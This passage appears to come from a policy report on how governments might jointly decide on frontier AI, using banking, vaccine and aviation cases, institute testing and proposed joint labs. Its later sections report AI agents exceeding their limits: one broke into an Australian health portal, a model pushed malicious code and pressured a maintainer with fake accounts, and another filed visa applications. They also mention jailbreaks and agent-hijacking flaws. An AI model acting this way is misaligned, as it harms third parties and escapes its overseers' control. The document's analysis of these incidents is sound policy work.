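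The American attack in Somalia on 12 July 1993 is an opposite case that supports the argument. It was quick because nobody consulted the other contingents, and it deepened the quarrel that ended Italian participation in the hunt. But slow approval does not always help. At Srebrenica, the refusals neither brought the UN and NATO closer together nor protected the people in the town. Delay is worthwhile when it keeps a partner whose help the operation needs and does less harm than losing that help would.

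By that test, the United States has less reason to be patient with allies over hosted AI models than it had over Kosovo. It needed Italy's airfields to bomb Yugoslavia, but did not need any ally's permission to have Fable and Mythos switched off in June 2026. Allies who want to be consulted will have to offer something Washington would miss, such as evidence from attacks on their own networks, data centres that run American models, or testers who find what American testers overlook.

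## Which civilian authorities decide jointly within hours or days?

The European Union's banking authorities can decide together overnight what happens to a failing bank. Medicine regulators are slower, and the EU took almost three weeks longer than Britain to authorise its first Covid-19 vaccine. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft within hours, but each does so alone. The banking authorities are fast largely because their governments had already given up the right to refuse. The governments that sent troops to Somalia and Kosovo had kept that right.

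### A 24-hour procedure for failing banks

When a bank runs out of cash, the authorities need a solution before it opens the next morning. They call this "resolution", which means selling, splitting or recapitalising the bank so that customers can still use their accounts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out the procedure for large banks in the euro area:

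1. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises these banks, declares that a bank is failing or likely to fail. It first consults the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency in Brussels. If the ECB does not act, the Board can announce that it intends to make the declaration itself, and may do so after three days.
2. The Board checks that no private rescue would work in time and that resolution is in the public interest. It then adopts a scheme for the bank's shares, debts and business.
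3. The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to it. In the first 12 hours, it can also ask the Council, where the member governments sit, to object that the scheme is not in the public interest or to rule on a large change in the money it takes from a common fund. The Council decides by simple majority.
4. If the Commission objects, the Board has eight hours to revise the scheme. If the Council finds no public interest, the bank closes under national law.
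5. National authorities carry out the scheme.

The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016 228* (2016) explains that ministers vote in writing because the deadline is so tight. Authorities from the countries concerned take part in the Board's discussion, and the members try to reach consensus. If they fail by the chair's deadline, the Board's full-time members decide by majority, so a country cannot block a decision about its own bank.

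The procedure resembles NATO's silence procedure, since a scheme can take effect only if nobody objects within 24 hours. But the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in June 2024 that the Commission must explicitly endorse a scheme and then defend it in court, so only the Council can consent by staying silent. The judges reasoned that the EU treaties do not let an agency make broad policy choices unless an institution takes responsibility for them. Governments that set up a joint AI office might face similar limits on what they can delegate to its experts.

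### Banco Popular's last night

Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, lost almost €3.5 billion in 2016, and customers withdrew large sums the following spring. *Algebris (UK) and Anchorage Capital Group v Commission* (2022), a judgment of the General Court of the European Union, gives a detailed timeline of what followed.

On 23 May 2017, the Board hired the accounting firm Deloitte to value Popular. On 31 May, Reuters reported that the Board's chair had warned EU officials about the bank, and the ECB later singled out the withdrawals that followed this report. On 3 June, the Board told Spain's resolution authority, the FROB, to approach five possible buyers. Two declined and the ECB excluded a third. On 5 June, Popular borrowed emergency cash from the Bank of Spain, which then said it could not lend any more.

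On Tuesday 6 June, the ECB concluded that Popular would be unable to pay its debts by the next day. Popular's own directors agreed that it was likely to fail. Deloitte valued the bank at between minus €8.2 billion and €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. Bids were due at midnight. Of the two remaining potential buyers, BBVA dropped out and Santander offered €1 at 3:12 a.m. The Single Resolution Board sent its scheme to the Commission at 5:13, and the Commission endorsed it at 6:30. Popular opened that morning as part of Santander, and the Board (2017) announced that the sale protected all depositors. Shareholders and the holders of Popular's riskiest bonds lost their entire investment.

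The Commission could decide in 77 minutes because it already knew the case. One of its officials attends the Board's meetings as a permanent observer and can see all the documents. The authorities had also been preparing for two weeks. They had a plan from December 2016, which would have made bondholders absorb the losses and kept the bank independent, but they dropped it because it did not suit a bank running out of cash. The plan was less useful than the rules on who would decide and who would bear the losses.

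Investors sued, and the litigation has lasted much longer than the decision. Courts were still ruling on investors' claims eight years later, although the sale stood. In June 2022, the General Court dismissed five actions in full, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On complex economic questions, EU judges look only for serious errors and do not substitute their own assessment. The Single Resolution Board had refused compensation in March 2020 because it concluded that investors would have fared no better if Popular had gone through ordinary insolvency. The General Court upheld this refusal too, the Board reported. In September 2025, the Court of Justice's *Banco Popular* (2025) established that investors who had sued before the sale could pursue Santander, unlike those who sued afterwards.

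In March, the European Union (2026) adopted amendments that kept the 24-hour limit and mostly added time for preparation. From May 2028, supervisors will have to warn the Board as early as possible when a bank is at material risk of failing, and the Board will be able to order a draft scheme in advance.

The procedure has a short record, and governments have sometimes avoided its strict rules on losses. Less than three weeks after the Popular sale, the Board decided that resolving two failing banks in the Veneto region was not in the public interest. Italy then wound them up under its own law and spent about €4.8 billion of public money to help another bank take over their business. In March 2022, the Board used the procedure again for the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank. This time the authorities first froze most payments for about two days while they found buyers.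 Briefly suspending a hosted AI model could similarly give authorities more time.

### One vaccine, two routes to approval

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the EU authorised it 19 days later. Both regulators had been reviewing the trial data since October, as the companies produced it, so they had much the same evidence.

Britain used a rule that allows the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in an emergency. A single agency, the MHRA, assessed the vaccine, and ministers accepted its advice. British law also protected the manufacturer and health workers from most civil claims over such emergency use.

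The EU instead chose a conditional marketing authorisation, which is valid in every member state and obliges the company to keep supplying data. Regulators from two countries lead the assessment for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and a committee with a member from each country adopts an opinion, by majority if necessary. The Commission then usually has about two months to decide, but in December 2020 it took only a few hours. The committee also met eight days earlier than planned, after governments pressed for a faster decision.

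Britain was still applying EU medicines law when it authorised the Pfizer vaccine ahead of the EU. That law lets any member state authorise a medicine for emergency use at home, so Britain could have done this without Brexit. The 27 EU members could have done the same but chose to wait for each other. Hungary used this power a month later for Russia's Sputnik V.

Britain vaccinated more than half a million people before the EU gave its first doses. The EU's single decision covered 27 countries, including small ones that would have struggled to do a full assessment alone. The EU's route also required more checks, which the EMA argued at the time made its procedure more appropriate, so the number of governments does not explain the whole 19-day gap.

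### The AstraZeneca pauses

The EU authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine jointly in January 2021, but its members decided separately whether to suspend it. On 11 March, Denmark paused its use after reports of blood clots, and Norway and Iceland followed the same day. The European Medicines Agency responded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, but Germany, France, Italy and Spain paused the vaccine on 15 March. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, called the pause a political choice and said that Italy had stopped because other countries, including Germany and France, had.

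On 18 March, the EMA's safety committee recommended that vaccination continue. About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the committee had examined 25 cases of unusual clots. It found no increase in clots overall but could not rule out a link to these rare ones. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day, but Denmark never did. France at first limited it to people aged 55 and over.

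In April, the EMA concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. Denmark's worry was therefore justified, though most governments still found the vaccine worth using. The pauses also hurt public confidence. YouGov polls published on 22 March found that most people in Germany, France and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe.

EU law allows a member state to suspend a medicine in its own territory when health is at urgent risk, so one cautious government could act without asking the rest. Others then came under pressure to follow, because a minister who alone kept the medicine in use would have taken the blame for the next death. But everyone knew that the EMA would report within days, which probably kept most of the pauses short, whereas Anthropic's customers had no such timetable in June 2026.

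### Reviewing cancer drugs in parallel

Regulators can also save time by working together while each still makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Project Orbis in May 2019 so that several countries could review a cancer drug at once. The FDA's *Project Orbis* page now lists eight partners: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland.

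In the first review, the United States, Australia and Canada approved a treatment for advanced endometrial cancer on the same day, 17 September 2019, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. In the project's first year, the median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners, according to RAPS's *OCE year 4 progress despite a pandemic*.

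*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) compares Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs. The first column of figures below shows how much sooner companies applied to each partner regulator after applying to the FDA, and the second shows how that regulator's review time changed. All the figures are medians.

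| Regulator | Application arrives sooner by | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Switzerland | 233 days | 120 days shorter |
| Canada | 165 days | 77 days shorter |
| Brazil | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days | 94 days shorter |

Patients in Australia and Switzerland may therefore have gained access roughly a year sooner. In most of these countries, earlier applications by companies saved more time than faster reviews by regulators. The comparison probably overstates Orbis's effect, because a drug has to qualify for the FDA's priority review to take part, and companies already have good reason to launch such promising drugs quickly.

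Decisions under Orbis also became less simultaneous as it grew. FDA slides covering Orbis's first three and a half years show a median gap of 5.8 months between the FDA's decision and a partner's. Partners can join the FDA's review meetings if they receive the application before the FDA decides. But Skerritt and colleagues point out that in the most common of the three types of Orbis application, the partner typically receives the application only after the FDA has approved the drug. The partner can then read the FDA's review but can no longer influence it.

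Through the Access Consortium, medicines regulators in Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide each application among themselves, and each part usually gets only one full review. This requires fewer staff, but every country has to wait for the slowest part. During the pandemic, the regulators decided that dividing applications would take too long, so they shared information instead.

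**Mutual recognition**, in which states accept each other's approvals, should be faster still, since it removes the second review. Britain has a one-sided version for medicines, but its regulator still has 60 days to recognise another country's approval, and the scheme excludes many of the most novel drugs. New Zealand plans to require approvals from two major regulators, which is slower than requiring one but gives some protection against a single regulator's mistake.

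### Who grounded the Boeing 737 MAX?

Mutual recognition is much older in aviation. Under a 1944 treaty, countries generally accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly. The country where a new aircraft model was designed examines it most thoroughly, and others rely heavily on that work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the lead regulator for Boeing.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. The day after the second crash, China grounded the aircraft, while the FAA told other regulators it was still airworthy. On 12 March, the FAA repeated that it had no basis for grounding the MAX, but the EU's aviation agency, EASA, grounded it that evening. Canada and then the United States grounded it on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths.

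| Authority | Grounded | Cleared to fly again | Time on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | almost 33 months |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | over 22 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 18 January 2021 | 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |

The authorities that grounded the aircraft first had the least evidence. They were right about the danger, but the AstraZeneca pauses show that acting early on little evidence does not always turn out well. Grounding the aircraft also did less harm than suspending a vaccine in a pandemic, since most passengers could take another aircraft.

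Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. In October 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had not known enough about this software to assess it independently. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and other countries had relied on the FAA, so the approvals of many regulators rested largely on Boeing's account of its own product.

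EASA then stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. It insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, examined other critical systems and carried out its own test flights. Regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil tried out the new pilot training together in September 2020 but cleared the MAX on different dates. Brazil followed the FAA by a week, Canada by two months and EASA by ten weeks. China took more than a year longer than the FAA, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Trade disputes with Washington and weak demand during the pandemic may explain part of that delay.

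Recognition did survive for urgent safety orders. EASA automatically adopts an order from the regulator of the country where an aircraft was designed, unless it issues a different one before the order takes effect. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, and EASA adopted the order immediately. Governments that want mutual recognition of AI tests could start with warnings, because a country risks much less by automatically accepting another's warning than by accepting its assurance that something is safe.

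### What did the fast decisions have in advance?

A single authority can decide quickly with very little preparation, but several authorities that have to decide together need much more. China, acting alone, needed only the power to close its own airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX.

To decide jointly within hours or days, civilian authorities need a legal mandate that specifies who decides when members disagree. Spain could not veto the sale of Banco Popular, and no single country on the European Medicines Agency's committee could veto the Pfizer vaccine. Governments had no joint mandate for pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine or grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, so each chose its own date.

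They also need the same evidence before the deadline. The ECB, the Board and the Commission exchanged information throughout, and two teams assessed the Pfizer vaccine for all 27 countries. The evidence did not have to be precise, since Deloitte's highest and lowest valuations of Popular were €9.5 billion apart. But the MAX showed that the quality of a shared assessment depends on the regulator that made it.

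A deadline is useful only if everyone knows what happens when it passes. If the Council does not respond within 24 hours, a resolution scheme can go ahead without it. Officials handling Banco Popular also faced a harsher outcome if they did not decide in time, because the bank would have run out of cash on Wednesday whatever they did. No vaccine committee faced a comparable threat. Governments deciding on an AI model would have to write into the rules what happens if they miss the deadline.

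Finally, lawmakers had largely settled who would pay. Bank shareholders bear the first losses, and investors can claim compensation if they lose more than they would have in ordinary insolvency. The EU's vaccine contracts committed governments to cover some of the manufacturers' liabilities. Officials therefore did not have to negotiate over money overnight, although a government may still prefer to pay, as Italy did in its Veneto rescue. The American officials who withdrew Fable and Mythos had no comparable rule on who would bear the cost of a mistake.

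These cases are too few and too different to prove that all four conditions are necessary. The Popular sale is the strongest evidence, because the authorities had all four and acted overnight, but it involved one medium-sized bank with a willing buyer.

### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

EU members share a parliament, a court and laws that bind them all. The Commission can order the sale of a Spanish bank because Spain accepted that power in advance. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU share no such legal order. If the United States agreed to a 24-hour procedure for suspending models, it could still ignore the result, and its allies would have no court in which to challenge it.

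National decisions also protect people less well with frontier AI than with vaccines or aircraft. When Denmark paused the AstraZeneca vaccine, nobody in Denmark received it, and when China grounded the MAX, nobody flew on one in Chinese airspace. Country C could not protect its banks by blocking Tern within its borders, because the thieves are abroad.

Evidence about the safety of an AI model is also harder to interpret. No current test can show that a model is safe, whereas officials could count Popular's remaining cash, and the Pfizer trial had more than 40,000 participants. People may also adapt to what the authorities do. A hacker who loses one jailbreak will look for another, while vaccine side effects such as blood clots do not change in response to a safety warning.

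Popular's customers could still use their accounts on Wednesday because Santander had bought the bank. A suspended model has no buyer, so the nearest equivalent would be a weaker model that takes over its work, as one now does when Fable's safeguards block a request. Governments could require developers to keep such a replacement ready, so that a mistaken suspension would do much less harm.

Project Orbis is a poor guide to timing because a gap of 5.8 months matters less for a cancer drug that doctors will prescribe for years than for a frontier model that may have a successor within three months. None of these systems handles a decision as irreversible as releasing open weights, since regulators can still ground an aircraft or suspend a vaccine.

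## Can governments see the same evidence in time?

The officials who sold Banco Popular overnight had been reading the same documents for two weeks. Governments judging a frontier AI model rarely have the same evidence that early. The developer holds most of it at first and usually chooses which governments see it, sometimes under pressure from Washington. In September 2026, Britain's testers could not get Anthropic's newest Mythos model. That month, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal in June.

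### Who holds the evidence?

A minister who must decide tonight whether to suspend a model needs several kinds of evidence, and different people hold them.

| What the minister needs | Who has it first | How a foreign government gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer | By agreement with the developer |
| Test results | The developer and any institute that ran tests | From published summaries or by asking the institute |
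| Details of the safeguards | The developer | From the developer, which worries that a leak would help attackers |
| Intelligence about misuse | The developer, victims and intelligence agencies | Through intelligence channels, if at all |
| Reports of incidents | The developer, or the victim if it notices | Mostly at the developer's discretion |

The United States has the best access to evidence. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The NSA's classified cyber test will add results that most other governments may never see. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary agreements, but has no comparable government power behind it.

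Testers also get different amounts of access. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product learns what the safeguards block, but not what the model could do without them. In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute much more access, including prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI, working separately, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known trick, the flaws let an attacker take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

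A minister also has to know how hard the testers tried to get past a model's safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A test that found no jailbreak after two hours would therefore be poor evidence that none exists.

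### Two institutes, two rankings

The American and British institutes began testing unreleased models together in 2024, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each ran its own tests, and they came to opposite conclusions about whether o1 was better at hacking than other models. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best other model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them its own and unpublished. o1 solved 36% of the ones the institute rated as apprentice level, and the best other model solved 46%.

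The institutes' results could differ without either being wrong, because public challenges may have been in a model's training data, and testers give models different tools and amounts of time. The gap in the American results was also only four challenges. But if the two governments had agreed to delay any model that was better at hacking than its predecessors, only one would have delayed o1.

The international network of AI safety institutes has studied such differences. In its first exercise, in November 2024, it tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. In 2025, testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain examined two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They checked whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private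 information. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the grades given by AI systems sometimes differed from those given by human reviewers.

Later that year, the same group tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in which model did best, so they varied settings such as the number of attempts an agent got.

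This is useful preparation, since a government can't interpret an ally's result without knowing those settings. But it isn't practice for an emergency, because the exercises took months, and the open-weight models in the first two had been public for some time, so no developer or government had to grant access. The United States took part in the 2024 exercise but isn't listed for 2025, although the other countries need its evidence most.

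### Britain waits for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro reported that, for the first time, Britain's institute did not take part in testing before an Anthropic release, and that officials in London worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

On 24 September, Politico reported a likely explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The official reason, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

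The companies were formally free to refuse. But the Commerce Department had switched off Anthropic's models less than four months earlier, and few executives would have wanted to risk the consequences of refusing.

The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in late summer, which does not fit easily with the official's account. American agencies may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. Anthropic did not single out Britain, either. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee it still had early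 access to some of the most capable models.

The British government played the matter down in public while Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for a reversal. It called Britain a world leader in AI security and said it was working closely with Washington, according to Business Standard. On 12 October, a day after the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

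Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had good reason for caution, because an informal request had interrupted Britain's access and nothing published since would prevent another one. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that both companies launched further models in the roughly six weeks between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reversal.

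### How did Australia learn of the breach?

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public product was researching medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurer. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

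Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, Services Australia and, from 15 September, Australia's cyber intelligence agency |

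OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test runs. It said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reported that Services Australia checked that mailbox once a day and often received hoaxes there. Its staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, just before a weekend, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

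OpenAI later told parliament that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not yet know about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September. Even after the email, Australian officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the next day in New York. He called the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable.

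The agent took little of value, and Albanese later described the direct effects as minor. The delay was more dangerous than the theft, because the flaw was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it for almost three months, and OpenAI had known about it for the last month of that period.

### Did any rule require OpenAI to report it?

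Probably none did. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notifying the authorities was up to them and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

Australia requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026), but that duty falls on the organisation that suffers the intrusion, and Services Australia couldn't report this one because it hadn't noticed it. Australia's privacy law covers breaches of personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach.

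Foreign rules would have helped little. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a California state office, and it defines those incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office in Brussels within five days, but it is doubtful whether the code covers an internal model that broke into a website in Australia.

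If a 72-hour rule had applied to OpenAI from discovery, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A deadline that starts at discovery can even favour a developer that is slow to look, so a good rule would also require developers to check their agents' activity regularly.

Governments need to be able to act on a report, too. Federal auditors found that Services Australia notified the privacy regulator of 117 of its 165 breaches at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. In September, having a named duty officer who could be reached by phone would have saved more time than adding another clause to a statute.

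New rules are coming slowly. In November, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a government review. One is to consider requiring developers to report AI incidents by a fixed deadline, and another is to explore protection for those that report promptly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A third is for officials to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent harm by its model. This conflicts with the aim of prompt reporting, because a company that reports quickly may be handing over evidence for its own prosecution. The government plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it.

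The United States acted faster but left more unspecified. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared incident reporting mandatory, just after Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, 19 of them in August. The statement contained no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). If an American AI agent entered an ally's systems, the ally would still depend on the developer or Washington to tell it.

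### Does early sharing help attackers?

The White House's reason for making Britain wait is a serious one. A model like Mythos can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so anyone who gets it early can find ways into other people's systems. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026)). Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said this time had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

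In October, news of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, leaked before the emergency fixes were released. Several Australian government sites went offline for urgent repairs, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Testing also carries risks. During a test by the British institute in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, but it had run the test with internet access.

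But Britain's hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as America's, so a head start for American defenders leaves British ones exposed for longer. Two British government pilots with frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October, according to NDTV Profit. The United States has set up a group in which developers and essential services exchange information about flaws that AI has found (The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). Letting allied cyber agencies join such a group would protect their systems without giving the agencies the model.

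Australian government advice urges agencies to fix basic security before they buy frontier AI, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That is sensible for a ministry with outdated servers, and it weakens the case for giving every ally a powerful model. But judging a model takes different resources from defending a network, and a government that helps decide on a model's deployment still needs testers who have used it.

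Invented numbers can illustrate how many testers that might take. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous ability and each institute misses it 20% of the time, independently of the others. With one institute testing, a dangerous ability goes unnoticed in 2% of all models. A second institute cuts this to 0.4%, and a third to 0.08%. Suppose also that each added institute brings a 1% chance of a damaging leak per model tested. If a leak does as much harm as a missed danger, the second institute is worth adding, because for every 100 models it prevents 1.6 misses and causes one leak on average. The third is not, because it prevents only about 0.3 misses. If a leak did a quarter as much harm, the third would be worth adding, but a fourth would not.

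On these assumptions, very few institutes should have early access to the model, but many governments can receive the conclusions from testing. The case for giving a second institute access depends on it running independent tests, which a summary of American results cannot replace.

### Cleared staff, common tests and simultaneous access

The agencies could give one or two allied institutes access to a model on the same day they get it. If Washington insisted on a week alone with the model, British testers would still have about three weeks of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. A short American head start does little harm as long as it has a fixed end, but no end date was made public for the September request.

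Allied testers can use a hosted model without getting a copy of the weights, and the developer can record what they do. But the developer might then see the testers' secret questions, including ones about biological weapons, and could train its next model to pass. A sealed system that neither side could inspect alone would reduce the risks to both sides, but it would take time to build, so it should be in place before any emergency.

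A common test protocol would fix the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools and the method of grading. Each institute could run this protocol and add its own private tests, so that governments could compare some results without all relying on the same questions. A second institute with standing access could start reproducing a suspicious result the same day.

Secret intelligence is much harder to share. The Five Eyes countries have long exchanged it and have staff with the necessary security clearances, but most of the countries behind the September call for control of frontier AI are not members. Even among members, the agency that supplied a secret normally decides who else may read it, and American agencies can bar all foreigners from reading a document.

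A clearance also solves only part of the problem. Suppose a British official reads an intercepted message showing that a criminal group is using Tern, the invented model from the earlier example. The official can advise ministers to support a suspension, but may be unable to explain why to Parliament, the developer or a hospital that has just lost the service. Australia has published its review's recommendations but not the review itself, apparently for national security reasons.

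Intelligence agencies have a partial remedy called a tearline. They divide a report into two parts, and the part below the line omits sources and methods so that more people can read it. For Tern, the shareable part might state that criminals are using the model against payment systems, how confident the agency is, which safeguard failed and what banks should do tonight. A bank could act on that. A government voting on whether to switch the model off would still have to trust the agency's claims without seeing the sources behind them, unless its own testers could reproduce the attack.

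## What joint institutions have been proposed for frontier AI?

Some researchers have proposed that several governments jointly build and own a frontier AI model and decide when to release it. No government would then have to rely on another's summary of secret evidence about the model. Other researchers would let companies build the models and set up a joint body to test them or check national regulators. Researchers in both groups have written much more about who should belong than about how members would make decisions.

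### One laboratory for the whole world

The most drastic plan comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes that a single consortium be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The consortium's members would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computing. The suggested limit is 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the ban would cover many models far below today's frontier.

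Any country could join, and the United States and China might promote the idea together. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and its sensitive computers would be cut off from the internet. Cloud companies would enforce the limit on everyone else, since they already measure how much computing their customers use. Members would also stop exporting AI chips to countries that did not join or that broke the ban.

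Hausenloy and colleagues give a default but no voting rule, deadline for decisions or terms for leaving. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, and if its researchers could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Since no current test can prove that, the consortium might release no general-purpose model for years. It could still share narrower scientific tools, such as tools for medicine. But members hoping for faster economic growth would probably press for a release, and the consortium would have no agreed way to settle the argument.

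### Partnerships with and without the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership led by the United States. It would include democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which the allies shared the cost and the United States got the aircraft first.

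Belfield considers decisions by unanimity, by one vote per country, and by votes weighted by contribution. He thinks each could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would act as a lead nation, notifying or consulting its partners and then deciding itself. The computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies could use the finished model over a network, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy of the weights.

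This arrangement could act as fast as the US government does. It would have changed little in June 2026, except that officials would have had to call the allies before cutting off Fable and Mythos. Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy and safety but last for feasibility.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a third plan, which leaves out both superpowers. Their memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published at Oxford, addresses what they call bridge powers, countries with good researchers and some computing power but not enough of either to keep up alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They expect the cost of the most expensive training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion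 in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford together.

The memo gives a more optimistic picture of talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left long ago, so a Canadian who has spent 15 years at a Californian company counts as potential staff. Some of these people would return for a well-funded public project, but surely not all of them.

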